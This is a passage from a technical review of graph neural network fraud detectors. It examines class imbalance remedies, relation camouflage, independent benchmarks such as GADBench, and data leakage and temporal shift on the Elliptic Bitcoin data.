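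All the scores above come from papers that propose a detector or test its rivals for comparison. GCN's Amazon score is 50.83 in one paper, 74.34 in another and 83.49 in a third. Tang and colleagues trained all the neural networks with the same learning rate and representation size. This treats the networks equally, but a setting that suits one may severely weaken another, as GraphSAGE's result on T-Finance suggests. Researchers proposing a new model also normally try many versions of it and far fewer of the older ones.

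Dou and colleagues report the best test result for each model after thirty training passes. Picking the best of several test scores inflates every model's score, especially if the model is unstable. Tang and colleagues used a sounder method on Yelp and Amazon, choosing each model by its score on separate validation data and averaging over ten runs.

Small gains on Amazon mean little in any case. The graph has 821 fraudulent users, and Tang and colleagues' split leaves about 330 for testing. With that many, an AUROC near 97 has a standard error of roughly 0.7 points. Testing two detectors on the same users makes the comparison somewhat more precise, but a gain of 0.2 points, like the one from adding GHRN's pruning to BWGNN, would have to recur over many splits to be convincing. Features alone already give a score of about 90 on this graph, which leaves little room to test how a model uses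 neighbours.

Yelp leaves more room for improvement, but researchers assign its reviews to the training or test set at random, which makes the task easier than the one a platform faces. With 40% of reviews in training, a test review has on average 0.86 neighbours by the same author whose labels were used in training, including reviews written later. A platform judging a new review has only the author's earlier reviews to go on, and a fraudster with a new account has none.

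A random split also makes training and test neighbourhoods alike, which favours every detector that learns how fraudsters connect. *Revisiting Attack-caused Structural Distribution Shift in Graph Anomaly Detection* lists time, annotators' habits and deliberate attacks on the graph as factors that can make these neighbourhoods differ. Gao and colleagues likewise mention earlier work that found severe performance losses when training and test graphs differ in heterophily, but they leave the problem for later research.

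### Filters that depend on features

Most of these detectors were built to counter relation camouflage, and many do so by relying more on node features. In its first layer, CARE-GNN computes similarity from the nodes' own features, without using the graph. Suppose a fraudster in the worked example changes only the text of its reviews, so that its repetitiveness score drops from 2 to 0. The filter now ranks its honest neighbours as the most similar and discards its accomplices, who still score around 2.

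A similarity graph has the same weakness to a greater degree, because a fraudster who copies the features of honest accounts gains honest neighbours without posting another review or making another payment. GHRN is somewhat harder to fool because it compares predictions, which can also draw on neighbours, but it too keeps a fraudster's edges when the fraudster's predicted score resembles those of honest accounts. PMP chooses the weights for labelled neighbours based on their labels. A fraudster cannot change those labels, but it can connect to accounts that the platform already trusts.

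How easily fraudsters can evade a feature-based filter depends on which features it uses. The date an account was opened is hard to fake, but the wording of a review is easy to change. Most fraudulent users in the Amazon graph are poorly disguised, so a feature-based filter looks effective there. Dou and colleagues trained their similarity measure on labels to recognise disguises, but it can learn only those already labelled. Retraining on new cases helps only if the platform first catches those fraudsters by some other means.

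## Model experiments on class imbalance: resampling, re-weighting and thresholds

Nearly all the detectors built to cope with mixed neighbourhoods learn from labelled frauds, which are scarce in practice. This scarcity harms a detector in three ways. Honest examples dominate the training error, few labelled frauds lie near any given node, and the usual cut-off of 0.5 misses frauds that the model ranks highly. Most remedies address only one or two of these problems, and published scores often combine their effects. AUROC and AUPRC are again on a scale of 0 to 100.

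### How rarity harms a detector

*Cost Sensitive GNN-based Imbalanced Learning for Mobile Social Network Fraud Detection* (2023) describes the effect on training: a GNN tends to label the rare class as the common one because this makes the error smaller. The standard remedies are to give each fraud more weight or to train on equal numbers of frauds and honest nodes. With enough data and a flexible enough model, neither would change the ranking. Suppose that a node with certain features and neighbours has a true probability $\pi$ of being fraudulent. A model trained with cross-entropy, the standard error measure for classifiers, learns the score $\pi$. If every fraud counts $w$ times, the model learns a score $q$ such that

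$$\frac{q}{1-q} = w\,\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

Weighting the fraud class by $w$ multiplies every node's odds of fraud by $w$, so the ranking of nodes does not change. A cut-off of 0.5 on the weighted scores flags the same nodes as a cut-off of $1/(1+w)$ on the unweighted ones. If rebalancing raises AUROC, the original training was imperfect, for instance because the network had learned to classify every node as honest.

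Rebalancing the error doesn't bring labelled frauds any closer to other nodes in the graph. This matters most for detectors such as PMP, which use the labels of a node's neighbours. On Yelp, with 40% of reviews in training, an average review would have about ten labelled fraudulent neighbours even if edges were independent of labels. The industrial graph in *Partitioning Message Passing for Graph Fraud Detection* has 0.54% fraud and about 20 neighbours per node. Under the same assumptions, only about 4% of its nodes would have even one labelled fraudulent neighbour.

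In the worked example from the theory section, honest accounts average 0 on a single score and fraudsters average 2. The cut-off that gives the fewest errors catches 46% of fraudsters when they are one account in ten, but only 10% when they are one in a hundred, although AUROC is 92 in both cases. Giving the classes equal weight moves the cut-off to halfway between the two averages, where the classifier catches 84% of fraudsters. At 1% fraud, it then raises almost 19 false alarms for each fraudster it catches.

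### A cut-off at 1% fraud

Suppose a better detector catches 80% of frauds and wrongly flags 2% of honest accounts. Among 10,000 accounts with 1% fraud, it catches 80 of the 100 fraudsters and flags 198 of the 9,900 honest accounts, or about 2.5 false alarms per fraud caught. For a fraud share $r$, the general formula is

$$\frac{\text{false alarms}}{\text{frauds caught}} = \frac{1-r}{r}\cdot\frac{\text{false-alarm rate}}{\text{share of frauds caught}}$$

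The same detector would raise 0.15 false alarms per fraud caught at Yelp's fraud rate of 14.5%, and 25 at a rate of 0.1%. A platform that cannot check that many accounts has to raise the cut-off and miss more fraud.

A fraudster can escape by scoring just below the cut-off, even if it still looks suspicious. If scores in each class are normally distributed with the same spread, the 80% detector has an AUROC of 98. The average fraudster then scores 2.9 standard deviations above the average honest account but only 0.84 above the cut-off. It can therefore escape by closing less than a third of the gap between its score and the average honest score, while still scoring higher than 98% of honest accounts.

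Such evasion would barely lower AUROC. If all 80 caught fraudsters lowered their scores to just below the cut-off, the detector would catch nobody. But each would still outrank 98% of honest accounts, compared with 98% to 100% before, so AUROC would fall by at most 1.6 points.

A fixed review budget makes this kind of evasion harder. *PREF-Gate* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measures how much fraud lies among the 5% of nodes with the highest scores, whatever those scores are. If the platform in the example always checked the top 278 accounts, it would catch all 80 fraudsters just below the old cut-off, because they rank next. A lone fraudster gains more from lowering its score than a group does, because one account's drop hardly changes the cut-off.

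### PC-GNN: balanced picking and chosen neighbours

Dou and colleagues gave every model they compared equal numbers of fraudulent and benign nodes in each batch, and GCN still scored 52.47 on Yelp. When they gave CARE-GNN more fraudulent than benign nodes per batch, its recall fell to 0.5, the score a detector gets on their measure if it gives every node the same label.

Liu, Ao and colleagues (2021), in *Pick and Choose*, combined balanced sampling with a change to the neighbourhoods. Their detector, PC-GNN, works in three steps:

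1. It picks training nodes with a probability inversely proportional to how common their class is. Each pass uses twice as many nodes as there are frauds, so roughly half of them are fraudulent. The probability also favours nodes whose neighbours have few links.
2. For each relation, it keeps the half of a node's neighbours whose predicted fraud probability is closest to the node's own. If the node is a labelled fraud, PC-GNN also adds similar labelled frauds as neighbours, even where no edge exists.
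3. It averages the chosen neighbours and sets the result next to the node's own representation, as GraphSAGE does.

The extra neighbours that PC-GNN adds make up for missing links between fraudsters who avoid dealing with each other. But PC-GNN uses a node's label to decide whether to add them, so it can do this only during training. Unlabelled fraudsters get no extra neighbours at test time, though the model may have learned to rely on them.

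Liu, Ao and colleagues tested PC-GNN on Yelp, Amazon and two private graphs, M7 and M9, from a credit service run by Alibaba. The rare class in M7 and M9 is users who failed to repay, which is not always fraud. The table gives AUROC.

| Graph | Rare class | No balanced picking | No neighbour choice | Full PC-GNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 14.5% | 78.4 | 78.5 | 79.9 |
| Amazon | 6.9% | 94.7 | 95.3 | 95.9 |
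| M7 | 0.8% | 74.3 | 81.3 | 81.9 |
| M9 | 0.7% | 65.8 | 76.7 | 78.5 |

Balanced picking adds little on the Yelp and Amazon review graphs, but it adds 7.6 points on the M7 credit graph and 12.7 on the M9 credit graph. Choosing neighbours adds less than 2 points on every graph. Balanced picking therefore seems to matter more when the rare class is close to 1%, though the credit graphs also differ from the review graphs in their features and edges.

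Without balanced picking, PC-GNN flagged nobody on M7 or M9, partly because Liu, Ao and colleagues did not lower the cut-off for this version, as they had for GCN, GraphSAGE and one other model. For those three models, they lowered it to 0.008 on the credit graphs. This is close to the 0.0084 that $1/(1+w)$ gives for M7, where $w$ is the number of ordinary users per defaulter (118).

### Training for AUROC

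Huang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *AUC-oriented Graph Neural Network for Fraud Detection*, train directly for the ranking. For a fraud node with score $s_f$ and a benign node with score $s_b$, their loss is

$$\big(1 - (s_f - s_b)\big)^2$$

averaged over all such pairs. Every pair contains one node of each class, so benign nodes cannot dominate the average however rare fraud is. They rewrite the loss in an equivalent form that handles one node at a time, which makes training in batches possible.

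Their detector, AO-GNN, alternates between training a GraphSAGE-like network with this loss and training a pruner. The pruner goes through a node's neighbours, choosing which edges to delete, and earns a reward when a deletion raises AUROC on the training set. The table shows how AUROC changed when Huang and colleagues altered one part of the method. Books is a small co-purchase graph with 1.9% fraud.

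| Version | Yelp | Amazon | Books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full AO-GNN | 88.05 | 96.40 | 71.74 |
| AUROC loss, no pruning | 86.80 | 95.88 | 67.20 |
| Cross-entropy, with pruning | 85.45 | 93.92 | 58.21 |
| AUROC loss, random pruning | 83.02 | 91.97 | 56.04 |

Replacing the AUROC loss with cross-entropy lowers performance by about 2.5 points on Yelp and Amazon and 13.5 on Books. Some of this drop may come through the pruner, whose rewards depend on how well the network ranks nodes. The comparison does not include a version with cross-entropy and no pruning, which would have isolated the effect of the loss. The Books result is also uncertain because the graph has only 1,418 nodes. Its test set contains about 11 frauds, so an AUROC near 70 has a standard error of roughly 9 points.

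The pruner's choices partly match the homophily measurements. Of the 122,147 edges it deleted in the Yelp test, only one joined reviews by the same author, the most informative kind. On Amazon, 42% of the deleted edges were shared-product edges, which make up 4% of the graph, and Huang and colleagues conclude that these edges are very noisy. But the pruner could delete at most ten neighbours per node in each relation, so if it always reached that limit, each of the three relations would supply a third of the deletions, whatever its size. In the corrected figures, fraudulent Amazon users also link to each other more often through shared products than through the other two relations.

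### Generated nodes and generated relations

SMOTE, an older method for data without a graph, creates extra minority examples by interpolating between existing ones. *GraphSMOTE* (Zhao, Zhang and Wang, 2021) extends the idea to graphs, where a new node also needs links. In the worked example, an interpolated fraudster's score lies between those of two known fraudsters. The extra nodes balance the training error, but they cannot represent kinds of fraud missing from the labels.

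Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) argue in *Grad* that a model will generate poor examples if it learns from fraudsters who already resemble honest users. Grad therefore leaves the nodes unchanged and generates new edges. It splits the nodes at random into groups of 32 and trains a diffusion model, the technique behind many image generators, to produce the edges within each group. A second network, trained on the labels, guides the diffusion model towards linking similar nodes. The final detector applies BWGNN's filters to the original and generated relations.

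On Yelp, AUROC was 84.83 without the generated relations, 92.54 with unguided generation and 99.08 with the full method. On Amazon, generation raised AUROC only from 97.79 to 97.89. The generated edges derive from the features, the original edges and the training labels, so they add no new evidence about any account. They could still make existing evidence easier to use, but near-perfect detection on Yelp is surprising. The full method's AUPRC on Yelp was 96.44. Liu, Hu and colleagues compared 14 methods, not including Grad, on identical splits, and the best reached an AUPRC of 81.04 on Yelp.

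Yang and colleagues also tested Grad on data from the payment service WeChat Pay, where about 0.33% of 441,640 users are fraudulent. Using generated relations raised AUROC from 77.14 to 94.33. In an online test, Grad scored 93.31, compared with 77.99 and 80.30 for the two models already in use.

Fraud was probably more common than 0.33% in the online test. When fraud is very rare, AUPRC can hardly exceed AUROC, yet one of the existing models had an AUPRC of 79.09 and an AUROC of 77.99, which is possible only if at least about 5% of the accounts in the test were fraudulent. The improvement may well be real, but we can infer little from it about how many false alarms Grad would raise across the whole platform.

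### Message imbalance and joint remedies

*Mitigating Message Imbalance in Fraud Detection with Dual-View Graph Representation Learning* (Song, Wei and colleagues, 2025) addresses the limited influence of labelled frauds on the rest of the graph. Its detector, MimbFD, first uses a variant of the PageRank algorithm to estimate how strongly the labelled nodes of each class influence every part of the graph. It then weights neighbours by these estimates, giving each unlabelled neighbour a learned mix of the fraudulent and benign weights. A second module reduces duplication between the parts of a node's representation, so that signals from the benign majority do not drown out the few that indicate fraud.

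MimbFD scored 96.62 on Amazon and 92.41 on Yelp, where the detector of Wang, Feng and colleagues scored 92.99. On Comp, a third fraud graph, MimbFD scored 65.12, the next best model 59.87, and the others between 51 and 57, little better than guessing. Removing either of MimbFD's modules lowered its scores on all three graphs. Both reduced versions still use labels and neighbours differently from a standard GNN, so these results do not show what balancing alone would achieve.

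FRAUDRE, a 2021 detector by Zhang and colleagues, addresses both imbalance and inconsistency, the tendency of connected nodes to differ. It emphasises the differences between fraudulent and honest nodes in each pair. In tests by Song and colleagues, it scored 93.27 on Amazon, 72.84 on Yelp and 51.37 on Comp, compared with 94.92, 80.90 and 56.66 for PC-GNN. Because FRAUDRE applies both remedies at once, these scores do not measure the separate effect of its imbalance handling.

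### Changing the number of labels or the fraud rate

Dou and colleagues kept each graph fixed and trained on 5% to 40% of the nodes. The share of fraud among the labels stayed about the same, so the experiment changed the number of labelled frauds but not the imbalance. The fraud counts below are approximate.

| Nodes in training | Yelp: labelled frauds | GCN | CARE-GNN | Amazon: labelled frauds | GCN | CARE-GNN |
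|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 334 | 54.98 | 71.26 | 41 | 74.44 | 89.54 |
| 10% | 668 | 50.94 | 73.31 | 82 | 75.25 | 89.44 |
| 20% | 1,335 | 53.15 | 74.45 | 164 | 75.13 | 89.45 |
| 40% | 2,671 | 52.47 | 75.70 | 328 | 74.34 | 89.73 |

Eight times as many labels raised CARE-GNN's AUROC by 4.4 points on Yelp and 0.2 on Amazon, but did not improve GCN's. A shortage of labelled frauds therefore does not explain GCN's weakness on Yelp. On Amazon, about 40 labelled frauds seem to be enough for CARE-GNN, probably because the features already separate most fraudsters.

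Zhou, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Feature Encoder with Synthetic Anomalies for Weakly Supervised Graph Anomaly Detection*, went down to 30 labelled anomalies and compared 13 existing detectors on five graphs. PC-GNN's average rank by AUROC was 7.2, behind GAT, a general-purpose network that learns how much weight to give each neighbour, at 5.8. On Yelp, PC-GNN scored 72.7, only slightly above the 71.2 of a model that ignored the graph. (The AUPRC scores from this study are not comparable with others. GCN ranked Yelp reviews almost at random but had an AUPRC of 47.5, so nearly half the test reviews must have been fraudulent.)

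Zhou and colleagues also varied the number of labelled anomalies from 8 to 120 while keeping the number of unlabelled nodes fixed. Most methods improved with more labels, but some existing detectors occasionally got worse. They suggest this is because additional anomalies introduce more varied and conflicting patterns. Their method trains a network to recognise five kinds of artificial disturbance, such as random new links, before it sees real anomalies. On Amazon, it needed 69% fewer labels than the best competitor to reach the same result. Unlike GraphSMOTE, it does not use the artificial nodes as examples of fraud to train the final classifier.

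Song and colleagues varied the fraud rate in the Amazon data, testing 5, 10 and 20 benign users per fraudster. GCN's recall was 79.12, 82.17 and 81.01, and MimbFD's was 95.90, 91.83 and 92.13. Neither model's recall fell steadily as fraud became rarer. Song and colleagues report only recall for this test, so a detector could have kept its recall up by raising more false alarms. They also do not explain how they changed the ratio. Removing users would alter the neighbourhoods as well as the imbalance, while hiding their labels would alter only the imbalance.

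### Rebalancing without changing how neighbours are used

Liu, Ao and colleagues ran the most direct test. They trained GCN and GraphSAGE normally, then lowered the classification threshold, and finally retrained both with PC-GNN's class-balanced node sampling but without its neighbour selection. The table gives AUROC followed by G-mean. G-mean is the square root of the product of the share of frauds caught and the share of honest nodes cleared, so it is zero if the detector catches no fraud.

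| Graph and model | Ordinary training | Lower cut-off | Balanced picking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, GCN | 59.8 / 4.8 | 59.8 / 43.7 | 61.2 / 51.1 |
| Yelp, GraphSAGE | 54.4 / 0 | 54.4 / 25.9 | 77.7 / 69.5 |
| Amazon, GCN | 83.7 / 19.0 | 83.7 / 57.2 | 87.7 / 78.2 |
| Amazon, GraphSAGE | 75.9 / 0 | 75.9 / 59.5 | 76.3 / 69.9 |

A lower cut-off recovers much of the G-mean without changing the ranking. The cut-off also matters for attack studies. GraphSAGE ranks fraudsters on Amazon fairly well, but with ordinary training it catches none of them, so its misclassification rate for fraudsters would be 100% before any attack.

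Balanced picking improves the ranking by 23 points for GraphSAGE on Yelp and 4 for GCN on Amazon, but hardly at all for GCN on Yelp or GraphSAGE on Amazon. The worked example predicts that GCN will fail on Yelp, because no class weighting can restore a signal that averaging has removed. GraphSAGE keeps that signal in each node's own features, so better training can recover it.

GraphSAGE's gain may not come from class balance, however. Its score on Yelp varied by at least as much between earlier studies, and the lowest score came from Dou and colleagues, who also used balanced batches. Unlike plain balancing, PC-GNN's sampling favours certain nodes based on their links, and the studies also trained for different lengths of time. Either difference could have improved a badly trained network.

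Balancing also does not reliably make a graph model better than a simple one. When Liu, Hu and colleagues compared models on identical splits, PC-GNN had an AUPRC of 80.97 on Amazon and 49.25 on Yelp, while a small neural network that used only node features had 88.45 and 52.45.

The best evidence that rebalancing helps on its own comes from the credit graphs, where PC-GNN with balanced picking alone beat PC-GNN with neighbour choice alone by 7 points on M7 and 11 on M9. The evidence is indirect because Liu, Ao and colleagues did not test a version with neither step. Both graphs are also private, come from one company and record loan defaults, and they do not report AUPRC, the measure most sensitive to false alarms at such low default rates. A firmer answer would need an experiment that changes only the balance of the training batches on a large public graph with about 1% fraud.

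## Independent benchmarks: do graph models beat simpler detectors?

Most of the scores so far come from papers proposing their own detectors. GADBench is the broadest check on those scores, comparing 29 models under one set of rules. In its tests, a tree ensemble given each node's features and plain averages of its neighbours' features beat nearly all the graph neural networks. The graph still helped on most datasets, and on one, performance depended almost entirely on it. Later re-tests on Bitcoin data cast doubt on part of the tree ensemble's lead. AUPRC and AUROC are again on a scale of 0 to 100.

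### GADBench's models and graphs

Tang, Hua and colleagues tested seven models that ignore the graph, ten general-purpose GNNs, ten GNNs designed for anomaly detection and two new baselines. Three of the five authors had earlier built BWGNN, the detector with several frequency filters, so the benchmark is not fully independent. However, its main finding goes against their earlier work.

They ran the models first with default settings, then with the settings from a random search that gave the best AUPRC on validation data. With full labels, a model trains on 40% to 70% of the labelled nodes, depending on the graph. In the few-label setting it trains on only 20 anomalous and 80 normal nodes, which is closer to what a platform has when it has just started investigating.

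The anomalies in all ten graphs arose naturally, but not all are fraud. On the Questions graph, for instance, the task is to predict which users stay active on a question-and-answer site. Averages over the ten graphs are therefore only a rough guide to fraud detection. Three of the graphs are financial:

- T-Finance has 39,357 accounts, and an edge joins two accounts with transactions between them. Human experts marked 4.6% of the accounts as anomalous, for fraud, money laundering or online gambling.
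- Elliptic has 203,769 Bitcoin transactions, joined by edges that follow the payments. Fewer than a quarter have labels, and 9.8% of those are illicit, for example scams or ransomware.
- DGraph-Fin has 3.7 million users of the Finvolution Group, a financial company. An edge means that one user named the other as an emergency contact. The rare class, 1.3%, is users with overdue loans.

T-Social is a social network of 5.8 million accounts, with edges between accounts that have been friends for more than three months. Its labels follow the same rules as T-Finance's, and 3.0% of the accounts are anomalous.

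### A tree ensemble with neighbour averages

A decision tree sorts nodes by a series of yes-or-no questions, each about one feature, such as whether a score exceeds some threshold. A random forest averages many trees trained on random samples of the data. XGBoost builds trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it. Neither uses a graph, so Tang and colleagues turned the graph into extra columns of the table:

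$$h_v^{(l)} = \mathrm{MEAN}\{h_u^{(l-1)} : u \in N(v)\}, \qquad \text{score}(v) = \mathrm{TreeEnsemble}\big([\,h_v^{(0)} \,\|\, h_v^{(1)} \,\|\, h_v^{(2)}\,]\big)$$

Here $h_v^{(0)}$ is the node's own features, $h_v^{(1)}$ is the average of its neighbours' features, and $h_v^{(2)}$ is the average of its neighbours' averages. The bars mean that the three lists are joined, so a Yelp review with 32 features becomes a row of 96 numbers. The averaging has no weights to train. Like GraphSAGE, the method keeps a node's own features separate from the neighbour averages. A tree can then combine the two, for instance by flagging accounts with a high repetitiveness score whose neighbours average a low one. Tang and colleagues call the versions RF-Graph and XGB-Graph.

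With default settings and full labels, XGB-Graph averaged an AUPRC of 61.1 over the ten graphs. BWGNN, which Tang and colleagues name as the best GNN, averaged 48.2, a gap of 12.9 points. (BGNN, which trains trees and a GNN jointly, averaged 49.5.) Three graphs account for 94% of that gap. BWGNN trailed by 52 points on Elliptic, 37 on T-Social and 32 on Yelp, but was slightly ahead on Reddit, Questions, DGraph-Fin and the crowdsourcing graph Tolokers.

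Tuning changed some scores greatly. On T-Social, GraphSAGE rose from 12.7 to 75.3 and GHRN, the detector that prunes edges, from 16.3 to 86.8. With default settings, both would have looked nearly useless there. The table gives AUPRC after tuning on the fraud-related graphs discussed here. A random ranking scores roughly the share in the second column.

| Graph | Rare class | Features only (MLP) | GCN | BWGNN | XGBoost, no graph | XGB-Graph |
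|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 9.5% | 87.34 | 45.65 | 91.48 | 91.88 | 93.33 |
| Yelp | 14.5% | 47.68 | 20.88 | 61.53 | 84.00 | 91.11 |
| T-Finance | 4.6% | 74.21 | 78.22 | 89.38 | 82.64 | 90.12 |
| Elliptic | 9.8% | 43.77 | 25.37 | 29.31 | 76.93 | 77.78 |
| DGraph-Fin | 1.3% | 2.69 | 3.80 | 3.97 | 2.75 | 3.79 |
| T-Social | 3.0% | 9.69 | 76.35 | 78.93 | 16.60 | 97.34 |

Even after tuning, XGB-Graph's lead over BWGNN comes mostly from two graphs, Yelp and Elliptic, where it is 30 and 48 points. On the other seven graphs in Tang and colleagues' tuned average, which leaves out T-Social, the lead is less than one point.

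### What Yelp and T-Social show about neighbours

For Yelp, the table includes two kinds of classifier, each with and without the graph. The neural network that ignores the graph scores 47.68, while GCN, which averages over neighbours, scores 20.88. Adding the graph to XGBoost (XGB-Graph) raises the score from 84.00 to 91.11. So a Yelp review's neighbours carry information about fraud, but GCN's averaging loses it, along with much of the information in the review's own features. The models rank in the same order with default settings.

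The choice of classifier has a larger effect than the graph in that comparison. XGBoost and the small neural network use the same features, but XGBoost scores 36 points higher. Tang and colleagues suggest that anomalies form scattered clusters, which trees can separate one by one, while neural networks tend to learn smooth boundaries. Their two-dimensional plots of the data illustrate this explanation but do not prove it. They also observe that GNNs do comparatively well on the three graphs whose features all come from text, where the columns are highly correlated and trees are at a disadvantage because they look at one column at a time.

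On T-Social, information from neighbouring nodes matters much more than the choice of classifier. Without the graph, the neural network scores 9.69 and XGBoost 16.60, while GCN scores 76.35. GCN also did well on T-Social in the paper that introduced BWGNN. In the table here, GCN beats the graph-free neural network on three of the six datasets.

### Few labels

Tang and colleagues found that, with 20 labelled anomalies, RF-Graph had the best average AUPRC at 43.4, 8.0 points above the best GNN. The graph's advantage disappeared on Yelp, where a random forest without neighbour features scored 27.4, compared with 23.6 for RF-Graph and 16.4 for GCN, which was hardly better than chance.

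CARE-GNN, which filters neighbours within each relation, did far better there, scoring 68.69 against 24.84 for XGB-Graph, which works on the merged graph. This fits the finding that a few same-author edges hold most of Yelp's information. But keeping the relations separate can't be enough, because two other networks that do so, RGCN and HGT, scored 26.46 and 28.49.

CARE-GNN's result is also hard to reconcile with the one its designers reported. In GADBench it reached an AUROC of 91.19 with 20 labelled frauds, whereas Dou and colleagues' best was 75.70 with over a hundred times as many. Tang and colleagues do not explain the difference, and until someone reproduces the score, it is weak evidence that relation-aware detectors need few labels. On Amazon, under the same conditions, CARE-GNN scored 58.95 and XGB-Graph 84.38.

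### Tests on later data

A platform trains its detector on past data, then has to score accounts that did not exist during training. Most benchmark results are transductive, so the model has access to the test nodes' features and edges during training, but not their labels. In an inductive test, the model has no information about the test nodes until it scores them. Tang and colleagues ran inductive tests on Elliptic and DGraph-Fin, two datasets that include time information.

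Tang and colleagues' table shows scores on Elliptic falling from 73.87 to 14.97 for GCN and from 89.58 to 76.20 for XGB-Graph. The higher numbers are almost certainly a mistake, because the column headed "Elliptic (Transductive)" repeats the scores they report elsewhere for T-Finance, for all five models and all three measures. The next table in this report instead uses the Elliptic AUPRC from their main results, with default settings.

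| Model | Elliptic, transductive | Elliptic, inductive |
|---|---|---|
| GCN | 21.9 | 15.0 |
| GraphSAGE | 32.9 | 19.6 |
| BWGNN | 26.0 | 22.5 |
| GHRN | 27.7 | 25.4 |
| XGB-Graph | 78.2 | 76.2 |

Hiding the test nodes lowers GCN's score by 7 points and GraphSAGE's by 13. It barely affects the tree-based XGB-Graph, which still ranks above the GNNs. The drop to a fifth of the original score did not occur.

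The same results show a much larger loss on Elliptic, where several models did worse with full labels than with 100. The features-only network's AUPRC fell from 45.0 to 22.7, GCN's from 43.1 to 21.9 and the random forest's from 85.0 to 77.3. The likely reason is that the splits differ. With full labels, GADBench keeps a dataset's existing split when there is one, and Elliptic's trains on earlier transactions and tests on later ones. The 100 labels are drawn at random from all periods. Illicit transactions are also rarer in the later periods (6.5% against 9.8% overall), which lowers AUPRC somewhat, but not by half. A few examples from the same period as the test data seem to help more than thousands from earlier ones.

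Maganti (2026), in *When Graph Structure Becomes a Liability*, tested this setting on Elliptic, training on the first 34 of its 49 periods of about two weeks and testing on the other 15. The models were scored by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of illicit transactions caught with the share of alerts that were right. A random forest scored 0.82, GraphSAGE 0.69, a neural network without the graph 0.55 and GCN 0.50. The random forest scored highest even though the neural networks had an unfair advantage, because Maganti stopped their training when their score on the test period was best.

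The random forest was still using graph information, however, because 71 of the 165 features in this version of Elliptic summarise a transaction's direct neighbours. The "raw" features therefore already include roughly what XGB-Graph adds, which also explains why XGB-Graph gains less than a point over XGBoost on Elliptic in GADBench.

Maganti's more striking claims are less well supported. GraphSAGE's F1 fell to 0.29 when the whole graph was visible in training, which Maganti attributes to messages passing between training and test transactions. But the paper describes the 49 periods as separate components with no edges between them, so such messages cannot exist. Test data could still have affected training through batch normalisation, which rescales values using statistics from all nodes in the graph.

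Maganti also reports that randomly shuffled edges gave a higher score than the real ones, 0.38 to 0.29, and concludes that the real graph is harmful. But the 0.29 matches GraphSAGE's score in the weaker setup. When trained on past data alone, GraphSAGE reached 0.69 and beat the network without a graph by 14 points.

### A market closes

All of Maganti's models, including the random forest, fail almost completely after period 42. The share of illicit transactions drops from 11.1% in that period to 1.8% in the next and 0.3% three periods later, a drop Maganti links to the shutdown of a dark market. In one breakdown, GraphSAGE's average F1 falls from 0.38 to 0.03.

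A new cut-off would not have helped GraphSAGE, although Maganti attributes its failure to a cut-off that suited the old fraud rate but not the new one. Its average precision, which does not depend on any cut-off, falls from 0.48 to 0.03 in the late periods, when about 3.7% of transactions are illicit, so its ranking is no better than random. Its F1 is still 0.03 in the last period, even though the illicit share is back at 11.8%. The illicit transactions after the shutdown apparently looked different from those the model had learned.

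### Information that should not be in the data

The tree models' strong results on Elliptic may be partly an artefact of future information leaking into the test. *Revisiting Elliptic++ for Bitcoin Forensics* (Liang, Trimborn and van Giersbergen, 2026) describes two ways this can happen. The split between training and test data can ignore time, and the features can summarise events that happened after the time of prediction.

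Šafář and colleagues worked out what most of Elliptic's anonymised features mean. Many features that look local to a transaction summarise the addresses involved, over a span that includes the test period. Every transaction by the same address shares those values. The labels are based on who controls an address, so a model can score well by recognising the address, without learning anything about illicit behaviour. Trees are good at isolating an exact combination of values, so this shortcut might favour them over neural networks, whose outputs vary more smoothly. If so, it would inflate XGB-Graph's lead on Elliptic, its largest in GADBench, though nobody has measured by how much.

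Liang and colleagues studied Elliptic++, an extension in which the nodes to classify are addresses. Its 55 features cover each address's entire history, and its standard split follows the order of rows in the file instead of time. They linked the addresses to the public Bitcoin ledger, recalculated each feature using only transactions up to the moment of observation, and split the addresses by first appearance. The random forest's F1 on illicit addresses fell from 0.846 to 0.291, no better than the simpler logistic regression. The comparison covers one dataset and does not include GNNs, so it doesn't show that they would do better.

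Labels can also leak into a model's features. Liu, Hu and colleagues point out that the share of known fraudsters among a node's neighbours is a legitimate feature only if it excludes the node's own label and all validation and test labels. Suppose a node counts as its own neighbour, as in GCN, and has nine other neighbours, all honest. The share is 0.1 if the node is a fraudster and 0 if it is honest, so the feature reveals the node's label during training. At test time the label should be hidden, so the model loses this information. If the label is included, the test is invalid.

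Their own detector has two models. One uses such shares, with these labels excluded, and the other uses no neighbour labels. The latter is a tree ensemble that takes as input a node's features, its neighbours' averages, the difference between the two and the number of neighbours, much like XGB-Graph. They use validation data to choose one model or decide how to mix the two. On Amazon and Yelp, they selected the model without neighbour labels in every split, and on T-Finance they selected a mixture.

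The resulting method beat the best published fraud detector tested by 3.9 points of AUPRC on Amazon, 7.6 on Yelp and 2.5 on T-Finance. The method's own developers reported these results, but the pattern agrees with GADBench.

### DGraph-Fin, where every model does badly

No model in GADBench reached an AUPRC above 4.3 on DGraph-Fin, where chance is 1.3. Tang and colleagues attribute this to the graph being very sparse, with 1.16 edges per node, and to nearly all users with overdue loans having the same features as some normal users. Neighbours can add little information when most users have only one or two, and no classifier can separate users whose records are identical.

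The graph does improve detection. With default settings, XGBoost has an AUROC of 71.6 and BWGNN 76.3, and GCN also beats XGBoost. But an AUPRC of 4 means that, on average, about 24 of every 25 flagged users would be false alarms. In the inductive test, XGB-Graph's AUPRC fell from 3.66 to 2.81, the largest loss of the five models. This is the only financial graph here where the tree method has no advantage. Falling behind on a loan may also be harder to predict than fraud, since many borrowers who fall behind never intended to.

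### Newer tests, 2025 and 2026

The pattern holds in insurance. *Inductive inference of gradient-boosted decision trees on graphs for insurance fraud detection* (2025) tests how well boosted trees and three GNNs designed for graphs with several node types find fraudulent companies. Trees without the graph beat all three GNNs. Adding features from nodes up to two steps away in the graph raised the trees' area under the precision-recall curve by 0.02 on a scale of 0 to 1. The most important feature was the company's legal form, which the trees without the graph already used.

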